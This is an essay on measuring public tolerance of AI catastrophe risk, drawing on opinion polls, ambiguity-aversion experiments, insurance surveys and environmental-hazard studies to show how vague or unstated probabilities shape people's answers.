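Most polls on AI danger already work this way. In September 2026, Politico published a poll for which the London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Express Tribune, 2026) reported most of the results, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) added the share who saw little or no risk. The Quinnipiac University Poll came out two weeks later.

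| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
| Politico | Whether to pause because AI is "good enough", or continue because of its benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all concerned |
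| Quinnipiac | Independent safety standards for AI companies, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac | What US AI companies should do | 30% stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Politico's choice between pausing and continuing is the closest of these to a question about tolerance, since it sets a danger against a benefit. But because of the words "good enough", someone content with today's chatbots could choose the pause without thinking the risk intolerable. Quinnipiac's question on safety standards mentions slower development as a drawback, but not how much slower. People who would support standards that delay development by a month may oppose ones that delay it by ten years.

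The options offered also matter. In the Politico poll, 48% chose a pause, while only 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose to stop and a larger group chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, though most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. A choice between pausing and continuing probably splits a large middle group that would rather do neither.

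Respondents may have different catastrophes in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents acting on their own. This problem comes more from short poll questions than from describing the probability as unknown, because a survey can describe the catastrophe exactly without giving its probability.

### Unpredictability and caution

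People who find AI hard to predict seem to want more caution. Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people to rate how predictable AI's effects on society are, from 1 (very unpredictable) to 7 (very predictable). In an experiment, the respondents then chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI, some meant to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" and others to strengthen innovation. Overall, they were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. This preference was stronger among people who had answered 1 to 3 than among those who had answered 5 to 7, as the researchers had predicted before collecting the data.

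This is what ambiguity aversion would look like in a survey with no probabilities, but other explanations fit equally well. People who call AI unpredictable may also think it more dangerous, and people who saw AI as a risk rather than an opportunity showed the same stronger preference for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg compared the groups on one trait at a time, so the results don't show whether, among people who rated the danger equally, those who see AI as unpredictable would still prefer safety more strongly. To answer that, researchers need a measure of people's attitude to ambiguity that doesn't depend on how likely they think the event is.

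### Measuring the attitude without a number

The ambiguity premium compares a matching probability with the average of the probabilities described, so it can't be calculated if the description contains no probabilities. Ellsberg avoided the problem because red and black were interchangeable in the unknown urn, so each had an even chance on average. Real-world events have no such symmetry, but in 2018 Baillon, Huang, Selim and Wakker published a method that doesn't need it. Henkel applied it to bets on the weather in *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity* (2022).

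The researcher first splits the future into three events, exactly one of which will happen. Henkel's events were a fall of more than 1.8°C in average temperature from one day to the next, a rise of more than 1.8°C, and a smaller change in either direction. A survey on AI could describe a hypothetical official register of serious AI incidents and ask whether it will list fewer than 100 next year, between 100 and 300, or more than 300.

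The next step is to find a matching probability for each event. Henkel's participants saw a list of choices between €10 if the event happened and €10 with a known chance, which rose from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. Someone who prefers the bet on the event to a 20% chance, but prefers a 25% chance to the bet, has a matching probability of about 22.5%. The participants then did the same for each pair of events, such as "the temperature will either fall or rise by more than 1.8°C".

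Let *s* be the average matching probability of the three single events and *d* the average for the three pairs. The two indexes are

**aversion: b = 1 − d − s**

**insensitivity: i = 3 × [1/3 − (d − s)].**

Economists usually write the second index as *a*. Suppose a respondent gives these answers about the register:

| Event | Matching probability |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 incidents | 25% |
| 100 to 300 | 40% |
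| More than 300 | 25% |
| Fewer than 100, or 100 to 300 | 55% |
| 100 to 300, or more than 300 | 55% |
| Fewer than 100, or more than 300 | 40% |

Here *s* is 30% and *d* is 50%, so *b* = 1 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and *i* = 3 × (1/3 − 0.2) = 0.4.

The aversion index compares bets on opposite events. The chances of "fewer than 100" and "100 or more" must add up to 100%, but this person's matching probabilities for them add up to 80%. The total is 20 points short over two bets, so the person's matching probabilities for bets on the register are on average 10 points lower than a neutral person's. The index is zero for a neutral person and negative for someone who prefers the vague bet.

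The insensitivity index measures how far a person's matching probabilities fall short of the increase they should show when a bet covers two events instead of one. On average, the chance of winning rises by 33 percentage points, from 1/3 to 2/3. This person's matching probabilities rise by only 20 points, 40% less than they should. Economists call this *likelihood insensitivity*, which means treating different probabilities as more alike than they are, as if all were closer to fifty-fifty. A person with an index of 1 would value a bet on one event as much as a bet on two.

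The method works without asking respondents how likely they think each event is, because their beliefs cancel out. Someone who puts the three chances at 80%, 15% and 5% and doesn't mind ambiguity will have those matching probabilities, which average 1/3. Their matching probabilities for the pairs will be 95%, 85% and 20%, which average 2/3. Both indexes are then zero, as they would be for any other three chances that add up to 100%. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) generalised the idea to other sets of events for which unknown beliefs cancel out.

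If we also assume that the range of probabilities a person has in mind is equally wide for every event, the indexes can separate the width of that range from the weight the person puts on the worst case. A single matching probability mixes the two together. In the worst-case-weight model, the width then equals *i*, and *b* equals (2*a* − 1) × *i*, where *a* is the weight on the worst case. The respondent above has a range 40 points wide and a weight of 0.75.

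### What more ignorance does

To test what happens when people know less, Henkel had each participant bet on the weather four days ahead and eight weeks ahead. Participants also gave their best guess for each event and used a slider to set a range showing how precise they thought it was. Among the 113 participants whose answers Henkel analysed, mostly students, the average range was 27 points wide for the near dates and 45 for the distant ones. The insensitivity index rose from about 0.5 to about 0.67, and rose most among people whose ranges had widened most.

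The aversion index stayed between −0.11 and −0.14, so on average the participants slightly preferred betting on the weather to betting on known odds. Knowing less made them respond less to likelihood but did not make them dislike the bets more.

If "nobody knows" has the same effect on people who think a catastrophe is unlikely, it could make them act as if the danger were much larger than they believe it is. Suppose someone with an insensitivity index *i* of 0.4 and no ambiguity aversion puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and that matching probabilities rise with belief in a straight line. Their matching probability is then *i*/2 + (1 − *i*) × 5% = 23%. They would refuse the gamble even with a threshold of 11%, which is more than twice their own estimate.

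The straight line can't be right near zero, where it would make an impossible event as bad as a 20% risk. The method also assumes that none of the three events is nearly certain or nearly impossible, but many experts think AI catastrophe is very unlikely. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018) warned in *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes* that extrapolating from moderate events to rare ones requires caution. In their experiment, people gave very unlikely events too much weight, and gave an event more weight when it stood alone than when it was part of a larger one. About a third of the subjects, however, were close to neutral.

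The bets would have to involve losses as well as gains, since Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, found that attitudes to ambiguity reverse between the two. Nobody can settle a bet on extinction. Researchers could measure the indexes with smaller AI events that will be settled within a year, such as entries in an incident register, but they would have to assume that people have the same attitude to ambiguity about human extinction. The method also takes six choice lists for one subject, which is a lot for a telephone poll.

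### Belief and tolerance in one answer

The most serious objection to leaving out the number is that people's answers then combine how much risk they think there is with how much they would accept. Suppose Anna thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2% and would accept up to 5%, while Ben thinks it is 40% and would accept up to 30%. If a survey gives no probability, Anna accepts the gamble and Ben refuses it. Ben therefore looks more cautious than Anna, even though he would accept six times as much risk.

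The same confusion affects trends. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed almost the same (45% and 44%). Liberals may now think the danger is greater, or they may be less willing to tolerate the same danger. A government would want to know which, because new evidence about AI could change how likely people think a catastrophe is but might do little to change how much risk they will tolerate.

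Telling respondents that "nobody knows" the probability is also less neutral than it sounds. It contradicts Yampolskiy and LeCun, who both think they know roughly what the probability is, and it may suggest that the experts have no useful evidence. The September polls avoided this by not mentioning the probability. But without being told that it is unknown, some respondents will treat a figure they saw in recent news as settled. A researcher who wants to study how people react to an unknown probability has to tell them it is unknown, and accept that this may change what they believe.

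### What "likely" means

Pollsters who leave out numbers often use words such as "likely" instead, and people interpret those words very differently. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. If they meant what the United Nations' climate panel means by "likely", they put the chance at 66% or more. Yet only 6% of all the voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% both called extinction likely and left AI off that list. Some of that 25% may think that nothing can be done or that extinction will happen long after their lifetime, but many probably meant something much weaker by "likely" than the panel does.

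In the Politico figures, the share of Americans who think AI could destroy humanity depends on which answers an analyst counts. It is 17% if only "almost certain" counts, 37% with "significant" added and 63% with "moderate" added. Nobody knows what chance a respondent means by "moderate", and some people may call a 1% chance of extinction significant.

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues, who gathered the 24-country data on the climate panel's phrases, found that readers came closer to the panel's meaning when its numerical range appeared beside the phrase. A researcher who wants to avoid numbers can't add that range. Describing the chance of catastrophe as "small" in a question is therefore worse than calling it unknown, because "small" implies a probability without making clear which one.

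### Asking for the belief as well

Researchers can separate belief from tolerance by asking the follow-up question about respondents' own estimates of the danger, and can also ask how precise respondents think those estimates are. Henkel's results suggest that people can judge this precision sensibly. Participants gave wider ranges for weather further in the future, and the width of their ranges predicted how they bet. Range width correlated with the insensitivity index at between 0.40 and 0.54, although nobody was paid for stating an accurate range.

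Adding a threshold question makes the answers informative about ambiguity too. Suppose a respondent's best guess is 5% and they would accept a known risk of up to 11%, but they refuse the gamble when told that nobody knows the chance. They must be treating the unknown chance as worse than a known 11%, which implies an ambiguity premium of more than six points. Someone with the same threshold and a best guess of 15% who accepts the same gamble has a negative premium. If people accept with a guess below their threshold, or refuse with one above it, their answers are consistent with a premium of zero and reveal much less about ambiguity.

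This test relies on small differences between answers that people may give carelessly. Henkel notes that survey respondents often say "50%" to express that they have no idea. A respondent who says 50%, has a threshold of 11% and accepts the gamble would seem to love ambiguity, when they may only have meant that they didn't know. Asking for a range as well helps to identify such people, because someone who has no idea should give a very wide one.

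Researchers also can't treat respondents' guesses about the probability as if they had assigned them. If most people who guess 2% accept the gamble and most who guess 30% refuse it, the second group may be refusing because they think the danger is greater, but the guesses may also depend partly on what people want. Someone who badly wants a cure for their child's disease has a reason to play down the danger, and someone who dislikes technology companies has a reason to play it up. To find out how acceptance changes with the probability alone, researchers have to vary the probability themselves, which they can do only by printing one in the question.

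## Whether vague odds make people more or less willing to accept a small chance of disaster

Researchers who state a probability in a survey question must also decide how to describe it. To correct for any effect of that choice on people's answers, they need to know its direction and size. Ellsberg's urn bets suggest that vagueness makes people more cautious, but those bets offered a moderate chance of winning money, while AI surveys ask about a small chance of losing something far more important. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu point out that Ellsberg suspected the usual result might reverse in other conditions. Later experiments show that it sometimes does.

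### The fourfold pattern

Reviews of these experiments usually report that people's attitude depends on whether the outcome is good or bad and on how likely it is.

| | Unlikely | Moderately or very likely |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | prefer vague odds | avoid vague odds |
| Loss | avoid vague odds | prefer vague odds |

Researchers often cite Trautmann and van de Kuilen's (2015) survey of experiments, *Ambiguity attitudes*, for this pattern. The survey also found mixed evidence on what strengthens or weakens these attitudes and on whether they predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

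Vague odds should make people less willing to accept the risk of an AI catastrophe that most experts think is unlikely. They should have the opposite effect on someone who thinks catastrophe is more likely than not.

Viscusi and Chesson (1999), in *Hopes and Fears*, studied 266 business owners and managers facing risks from climate change. Vague odds made them fear that the true chance of a loss was higher when the loss was unlikely, and hope that it was lower when the loss was likely. The switch from fear to hope came at an average risk of about 50% per decade, though the estimates ranged from 30% to 70%.

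### Why a vague small chance seems larger

In 1985, the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth explained the pattern by the way people adjust an estimate they don't trust. A person starts from a best estimate *p* and imagines what else the probability could be. If *p* is 1%, there is almost no room below it and a great deal above, so the adjusted figure ends up higher. If *p* is 99%, it ends up lower. Their formula is

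S(p) = p + θ(1 − p − p^β),

where θ measures how vague the estimate seems and β how much weight the person gives to lower values. With β = 1 and θ = 0.1, a vague 10% feels like 18%, a vague 50% stays at 50%, and a vague 90% feels like 82%.

With β = 1, the formula gives the same straight line as likelihood insensitivity, with an index *i* of 2θ. Adding the aversion index *b*, which is positive for someone who dislikes vagueness, gives the ambiguity premium for a bad outcome:

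**premium = b/2 + i(½ − p).**

Insensitivity raises the matching probability of anything unlikely, good or bad, so vagueness makes a small chance of a prize look better and a small chance of a loss look worse. Even someone with no dislike of vagueness (*b* = 0) would show all four attitudes in the table.

The reasoning about room above and below applies best when respondents hear that the probability is unknown. If they believe it lies between 1% and 19%, the range extends nine points either side of 10%, so there is no more room above than below to raise the estimate. On this account, a stated range should affect answers less than "nobody knows", provided people take the range at face value.

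### Two bags of coloured chips

The fourfold pattern comes from experiments that differed in stakes, methods and payment. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, tested all four parts of it with one design and 501 participants, each of whom faced a single kind of gamble. A vague bag held 100 chips in unknown proportions, with up to two colours for a 50% chance or up to ten for a 10% chance. Participants chose the colour that would count for them before learning what the bets were, so nobody could rig the bag. A known bag held exactly 50 or 10 chips of that colour. The experimenters gave participants €20 at the start and deducted any losses from it.

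Participants first chose between the two bags. They then compared the vague bag with nine known bags, and these comparisons gave their matching probability. Those whose matching probability was within one step of the neutral answer counted as close to neutral.

| Gamble | Chose the vague bag | Close to neutral | Chose the vague bag, leaving out people close to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 39% | 63% | 15% of 26 |
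| 10% chance of winning €20 | 58% | 70% | 71% of 21 |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 48% | 78% | 65% of 17 |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63% | 67% | 28% of 25 |
| 50% chance of losing €10, otherwise win €10 | 34% | 82% | 38% of 16 |
| 10% chance of losing €10, otherwise win €10 | 58% | 67% | 57% of 23 |
| 10% chance of winning €10, otherwise lose €10 | 67% | 81% | 85% of 13 |

For the unlikely loss, the case most like AI catastrophe, the two ways of counting give opposite results. Among all participants, 63% preferred the vague bag, contrary to the pattern, but among those who were clearly not neutral, 72% avoided it. The difference comes from the other 48 people, 39 of whom chose the vague bag. Indifferent people should split about evenly, so many of these 48 probably had a slight preference for vagueness, too weak to detect with a list that moved in steps of three percentage points. So most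 participants slightly preferred the vague loss, while a minority disliked it more strongly than the others liked it. The minority's median matching probability was about 15%, a premium of five percentage points.

The list of known bags may explain part of that five-point premium. For a 10% chance, the known bags ran from 1% to 25%, with three values below 10% and five above. For a 50% chance, they ran from 25% to 65%, with five values below 50% and three above. A careless person who switched near the middle of each list would seem to overrate a vague 10% and underrate a vague 50%, which is the fourfold pattern. The medians outside the neutral group were about 15% and 43% for both gains and losses, as such switching would produce. But the same people also followed the pattern when choosing between two bags, which involved no list. Those choices are better evidence for the pattern, although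 there were 17 to 26 people per gamble.

The gamble with a 10% chance of losing and a 90% chance of winning resembles the AI gamble, and its results were mixed. Slightly more than half of participants chose the bag with vague odds, a majority that could be due to chance, but matching probabilities showed a significant tendency towards caution. With even odds of winning or losing €10, two thirds avoided the vague bag.

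The published version has the milder title *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2018). The contrast between gains and losses also appears in a much larger study, *Off the charts* (2018), in which l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues tested almost 3,000 students in 30 countries. They found ambiguity aversion for gains in every country but much weaker aversion for losses.

### Insuring a machine

Ordinary Americans seem to dislike vague odds of a loss more than these students did. *Uncertainty and the Demand for Insurance* (Gandhi, Samek and Serrano-Padial, 2021) surveyed over 4,000 members of a representative US panel. Each respondent owned an imaginary machine worth 100 virtual dollars (five real dollars), which would pay nothing if it was damaged. They stated the most they would pay for full insurance in ten cases, five with a known chance of damage and five with a range around the same chance.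 The survey then drew a random price and sold them the insurance if the price was within their limit, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

Half the respondents also learned that all chances within the range were equally likely. The figures below are average prices, in virtual dollars, for the half who saw only the range.

| Average chance of damage | Range shown | Price when the chance was known | Change when the range replaced it |
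|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% to 3% | 27.2 | +2.8 |
| 5% | 1% to 9% | 28.7 | +5.4 |
| 10% | 1% to 19% | 29.4 | +3.1 |
| 20% | 8% to 32% | 36.1 | +4.7 |
| 50% | 46% to 54% | 56.4 | −1.2 |
| 90% | 83% to 97% | 77.5 | −1.4 |

The effect of ambiguity changes sign at around 50%, as Viscusi and Chesson found. The row for "1% to 19%" gives a rough idea of how large the effect might be for AI. Compared with a known 10% chance, the same group paid six dollars more when the known chance was 20% (35.4 dollars in total) and 3.1 dollars more when it was "1% to 19%". The extra 3.1 dollars corresponds to about five points of risk, so on average people priced "1% to 19%" like a known 15%. Someone who would accept a known risk of up to 11%, and who reacted to ambiguity in the same way, would refuse a gamble with a 1% to 19% chance of disaster.

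This conversion is fragile, because the prices people offered bore little relation to the risk. Respondents offered 27 dollars to insure against a known 2% chance of losing 100 dollars, nearly fourteen times the average loss of 2 dollars. They offered 30.0 dollars when the chance was given as a range of 1% to 3%, almost as much as the 30.7 dollars the same group offered for a known 10% chance. Even considering only the worst case can't explain that, since the worst case is 3%. Either many people doubted the stated range, or seeing a range raised their offers regardless of the numbers in it.

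The width of the range mattered less than the worst-case-weight model predicts. Around an average of 10%, ranges 4, 8, 14 and 18 points wide added 1.6, 2.4, 4.1 and 3.1 dollars, respectively. Under the model, the widest range should have added four and a half times as much as the narrowest, but it added about twice as much.

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the premium either. People who knew that every chance between 1% and 19% was equally likely, so that the average was 10%, paid an extra 4.1 dollars, slightly more than those who saw only the range. For "3% to 17%", Gandhi and colleagues found that respondents paid an extra 3.3 dollars whether or not they could work out the average chance. The main finding of the published version, *Attitudes Toward Uncertain Risks* (Gandhi, Samek and Serrano-Padial, 2025), is still that people dislike uncertainty about a risk.

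The American survey therefore finds that people dislike vague odds when a loss is unlikely, whereas the chip experiment finds that they are neutral or slightly prefer them. The American sample is far larger and more like the public that an AI poll would question, but what people would pay for insurance is a noisy measure of how bad a risk seems to them. A choice between two bags is a cleaner measure, but only 73 people faced the unlikely loss. *Responsible precautions for uncertain environmental risks* agrees with the American survey, finding that among small risks from contaminants in drinking water, people overpay most to remove the most ambiguous ones.

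### Chances of about 1%

Many estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe are below 10%. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu studied events with chances of about 0.5% to 3%, and put €300 in cash on the desk so that their 99 student participants would take the events seriously. A bag held tickets numbered between 1 and 200, but the students didn't know how many tickets there were or which numbers were on them. Each student picked six numbers. If a ticket with one of those numbers was drawn, the student won €300 in the gain version, or lost the €300 they had received at the start in the loss version.

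The researchers added the matching probability of one number to that of three others, then compared the sum with the matching probability of all four together. For someone neutral towards ambiguity, the two are equal. In the loss version, the sum was higher by 0.75 points at the median, and by 0.80 and 0.95 points in two similar comparisons. In the gain version, it was higher by between 0.15 and 0.45 points.

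If matching probabilities rise in a straight line over this small range, the excess is the line's intercept. A vague 1% chance of loss would then feel like a known chance of about 1.8%, a small absolute increase that nearly doubles the perceived risk.

### When people see only one description

Most of these experiments let people compare vague odds with known ones, and the comparison itself may cause much of the dislike of vague odds. The psychologists Craig Fox and Amos Tversky proposed this in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance* (1995). In their version of the two-urn problem, 141 students said how much they would pay for bets that could win $100. Those who priced both bets offered an average of $24.34 for the known urn and $14.85 for the unknown one. When each student priced only one bet, the gap disappeared, with averages of $17.94 for the known urn and $18.42 for the unknown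 one. Fox and Tversky used the term *comparative ignorance* for the idea that people feel ignorant about a vague bet when they can see a clearer one or think of someone who knows more. A 2001 replication by Chow and Sarin found that the gap shrank but did not disappear when people saw only one bet.

A poll that shows each respondent one description will therefore probably find a smaller effect than the matching probabilities imply, because people have to compare vague odds with known ones to give a matching probability. The studies of ranges and conflicting figures described earlier found something similar. The order of the questions also matters, because a respondent who has already stated the highest known risk they would accept can compare that figure with a vague one such as "between 1% and 19%". Wordings that mention experts may also remind people that others know more than they do.

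Smaller effects are harder to detect. In the earlier example, 35% of people accept a known 10% risk and 20% accept a known 20% risk, so acceptance falls by 1.5 points for each extra point of risk. If giving the risk as a range makes it feel two points higher, acceptance falls by three points, from 35% to 32%. A researcher would need just under 4,000 respondents for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level. If the premium were five points, about 600 for each wording would be enough. Many polls question only 1,000 or 2,000 people in all, so a poll that found no difference between two wordings would not rule out a premium of two points.

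### How much people differ

People can react to vague odds in opposite ways, which an average premium doesn't show. In the American survey, the premium's standard deviation was between 14 and 20 virtual dollars, several times the average, although careless answering caused some of that spread. People who offered more to avoid known risks also tended to add less for vagueness, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.35. Errors in people's answers could explain part of this, because someone who accidentally overstates the price for a known risk will seem both more afraid of risk and less bothered by vagueness. But the correlation was about as strong after correcting for such errors. If attitudes to AI follow the same pattern, researchers can't estimate the effect of vague wording by adding one average premium to everyone's threshold.

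In the experiment that Dembo and colleagues analysed, worst-case weights averaged just above 0.5, with few below 0.45 and nearly all below 0.65. For "1% to 19%", those limits give matching probabilities of 9.1% and 12.7%, so most people's premium would be less than three points, and some would be negative. The method slightly favours neutrality, because the researchers chose the weight closest to 0.5 whenever several fitted a person's choices equally well. The even split between people whose choices fit the worst-case-weight model and those whose choices fit a single probability excludes the 12.3% whose choices fit both equally well.

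Many experiments, including the chip and ticket studies, pay for one decision picked at random, which may also hide some ambiguity aversion. Dembo and colleagues cite an experiment in which this method roughly halved measured aversion, because people could hedge by spreading their bets across decisions. They think their own data are less affected, because people made 50 different choices one after another and couldn't plan them together. An AI survey doesn't pay respondents based on the outcome, so they can't hedge this way.

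### Predictions for AI at 1%, 10% and 50%

Researchers can describe the same AI gamble as a 10% chance of catastrophe or a 90% chance that things go well. The first is an unlikely loss and the second is a likely gain, so the fourfold pattern predicts aversion to vagueness either way. In the formula, insensitivity raises a vague 10% chance of catastrophe by 0.4 × *i* and lowers a vague 90% chance of success by the same amount. The predicted effect of vagueness therefore differs between the two framings only if *b* does. The data from 30 countries suggest that *b* is larger for gains, so vagueness should put people off more when the question is about success.

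| Average chance of catastrophe | Vague odds given as a chance of catastrophe | Vague odds given as a chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | feels like nearly 2%, so slightly fewer accept | feels like about 2%, so slightly fewer accept |
| 10% | feels like 10% to 15%, so acceptance stays the same or falls | probably falls more |
| 50% | little effect, or slightly more accept | fewer accept |

The 1% figures come from the ticket experiment. In its gain version, people treated near-certain prizes as about 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points less likely than they would have if they were neutral about ambiguity, so a vague 99% chance of success feels like about 98%, almost the same as in the loss version. The 10% figures reflect the disagreement between the chip experiment and the American insurance survey. At 50%, both studies suggest little effect when the question mentions only a loss, but two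 thirds of participants avoided the vague bag when they could win or lose €10. An AI question names a benefit as well as a catastrophe, so the right-hand column is the safer guide at 50%.

These predictions assume that respondents compare vague odds with known ones, so they probably overstate the effect in a poll that shows each person only one wording. They also apply only to respondents whose thresholds are close to the stated risk. For a stated risk of 1%, these are mainly people with thresholds between 1% and 2%.

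### From €20 to extinction

Participants in these experiments could not lose anything they already owned. The chip experiment took losses from a €20 gift and the ticket experiment from a €300 gift, so some people may have thought of a loss as a smaller gain. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu call their version a "loss frame" for this reason. An AI catastrophe would take away things people already have, and would take them from everyone else too. People might be more or less cautious with other people's lives than with their own money, and we can't tell which from these experiments because participants risked only their own money.

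The models also differ on the effect of higher stakes. In the worst-case-weight model, the premium doesn't depend on the stakes, so someone who treats "1% to 19%" as 11.8% when €20 is at risk would do the same for human extinction. In the smooth model, the premium grows with the size of the loss. With φ(x) = −exp(−kx), two equally credible estimates of 1% and 19%, and *k* = 0.05, the premium is about 0.02 percentage points, too small for any laboratory experiment to detect. If the loss is a hundred times worse on the person's own scale of utility, *k* becomes 5 and the premium rises to about two points. A person who seems neutral about ambiguity when €20 is at stake could therefore be averse to it when facing catastrophe, without any change in attitude.

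## What surveys on environmental hazards found when the odds were vague

Environmental economists were surveying the public about pollution, nuclear waste and climate change long before pollsters asked about AI. These hazards threaten whole communities and scientists dispute their probabilities, so they resemble AI catastrophe more closely than a €20 bet does.

### Two studies that disagree

In *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991) asked 646 people recruited at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina, to choose between two areas they might have to move to. Pollution in each area caused some cases of a nerve disease or, in other versions, a fatal lymph cancer, though fewer than where participants already lived. Participants saw the results of two conflicting studies for Area A and a single figure for Area B. The computer adjusted the Area B figure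 until they found the two areas equally bad, which made the final figure a matching probability.

When the studies found 150 and 200 cases of nerve disease per million people, the average matching probability was 178 per million, just above the midpoint of 175. When the studies found 110 and 240, the average was 191, an ambiguity premium of 16 cases per million, or 9% of the midpoint. But these people had seen the lower figure first. Viscusi and colleagues showed others the higher figure first, and told some that the study listed last was more recent.

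| Studies of Area A, in the order shown | People | Average matching probability (per million) | Answered exactly 110 | Answered exactly 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, then 240 | 58 | 191 | 0 | 13 |
| 240, then 110 | 29 | 170 | 4 | 1 |
| 110, then 240 (more recent) | 94 | 197 | 0 | 23 |
| 240, then 110 (more recent) | 74 | 159 | 18 | 0 |

The median was between 175 and 185 in every group, so the typical person roughly averaged the two studies. The means differ mainly because some people believed one study and ignored the other. Almost a quarter of those who saw the 240 figure last answered exactly 240, and about a fifth of those who saw the 110 figure last answered exactly 110. Averaged over the two orders, the premium is only three to six cases per million, or 2% to 3% of the midpoint, so most of the first group's apparent dislike of vagueness came from the order in which they saw the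 studies.

An order effect of this size could change someone's answer about AI. In the worst-case-weight model, people who saw the undated studies put a weight of 0.62 on the higher figure if it came last and 0.46 if it came first. With experts who say 1% and 19%, those weights give matching probabilities of 12.2% and 9.4%. Someone with an 11% threshold would refuse the gamble if the pessimists' estimate came last and accept it if that estimate came first. The pollution risks were hundreds of times smaller than 10%, so the exact weights may not hold for AI, but randomising the order is easy. Dates are harder to deal with because a recent estimate may rest on better evidence and deserve more weight, so a respondent who follows the latest figure may not be making a mistake.

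Viscusi and colleagues also tested lopsided evidence. They told people that studies of lymph cancer had found an average of 130 cases per million, and gave the highest and lowest results. When these were 135 and 105, the average matching probability was 130.4, almost exactly the stated average. When they were 155 and 125, it was significantly higher. People's answers rose with an unusually high result but didn't fall with an unusually low one, which suggests that fear of the worst case matters more than vagueness itself.

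Estimates of AI risk are lopsided in the same direction, so a figure like 99% may raise people's answers even when the range comes with a best estimate.

*Bayesian Decisions with Ambiguous Belief Aversion* (Viscusi and Magat, 1992), a related analysis also of 646 adults, found that ambiguity aversion grew with the gap between the studies, but at a decreasing rate. This counts against the worst-case-weight model, as do the American insurance survey's results for ranges.

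### Falling back on one's own opinion

People who hear experts disagree also have opinions of their own. Cameron (2002), in *Updating Subjective Risks in the Presence of Conflicting Information*, asked 608 students to predict the average yearly temperature for 2011–2020 in their region, where the recent average was 63.5°F. Students marked their best, highest and lowest guesses on drawings of thermometers, then broke a seal on the questionnaire to see two forecasts and marked new guesses. The forecast attributed to government scientists was either 65.5°F or 66.5°F, and the one attributed to environmental groups was either 66.5°F or 69.5°F. Cameron had varied the forecasts at random and told the students so afterwards.

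On average, a student's new best guess gave a weight of about 0.43 to their old one and 0.29 to each outside forecast. A plain weighted average described the students' answers better than the strict statistical rule, which gives more weight to sources that claim more precision. Cameron found no sign that the students overreacted to the forecasts.

The further apart the two forecasts were, the more the students relied on their own guess. Cameron's estimates imply, very roughly, that students gave their own guess a weight of a third when the forecasts agreed and a half when the forecasts were four degrees apart. Women gave more weight to outside forecasts than men did, but disagreement between the forecasts also increased women's reliance on their own guess more than men's.

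Cameron describes people's tendency to give conflicting forecasts less weight as ambiguity aversion, but it is a change in what they believe, and someone can discount sources that disagree without minding vague odds. The distinction matters for the expert conflict wording because AI experts disagree much more than the forecasts in Cameron's study did. Respondents may mix their own estimate into any figure a survey gives them, and Cameron's result suggests that they do so more when experts disagree. If someone who fears AI refuses the gamble because their own estimate of the risk is high, an analyst may wrongly conclude that they dislike the disagreement itself.

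Cameron concludes that people's beliefs will match the information in a survey most closely if the survey presents that information as a broad scientific consensus. A survey on AI could honestly do that only by asking people to suppose that experts agree.

### Nuclear waste on the road

People's own estimates of a risk can be far from official ones. The US government planned to store highly radioactive waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The economists Mary Riddel and Douglass Shaw surveyed 343 people in the south of the state, according to a release from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. On average, respondents thought that transporting the waste near their homes would cause 734 extra deaths per 100,000 residents, about 37,000 times the Department of Energy engineers' estimate of 0.02.

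Riddel and Shaw also asked whether people would stay in their homes or move away if offered various amounts of money. They estimated that the average household would need about $10,000 a year to make up for the danger. Of the environmental surveys here, this one is closest to the AI gamble because respondents had to say what would make a new danger acceptable.

The researchers measured how vague the odds seemed to each person, rather than describing the odds as vague. Riddel's *Risk perception, ambiguity, and nuclear-waste transport* used a *risk ladder*, a picture in which each rung stands for a level of risk, so that people could show both the most likely risk and how uncertain they were about it. People in focus groups strongly preferred the ladder to the probability curves that other researchers had used with students. In *A Simple Way to Elicit Subjective Ambiguity*, Yamane, Matsushita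 and colleagues developed another method, meant to be less burdensome for respondents, and applied it to the cancer risk from low-dose radiation in Fukushima. AI researchers could use either method to measure how precise respondents think their own estimates are.

Riddel and Shaw (2006), in *A Theoretically-Consistent Empirical Non-Expected Utility Model of Ambiguity*, found that ambiguity significantly affected both people's choices and the value they put on safety. Riddel (2011), in *Uncertainty and measurement error in welfare models for risk changes*, estimated that about 12% of the cost that waste transport imposed on the public came from uncertainty about the risk, and the rest came from the risk people believed they faced.

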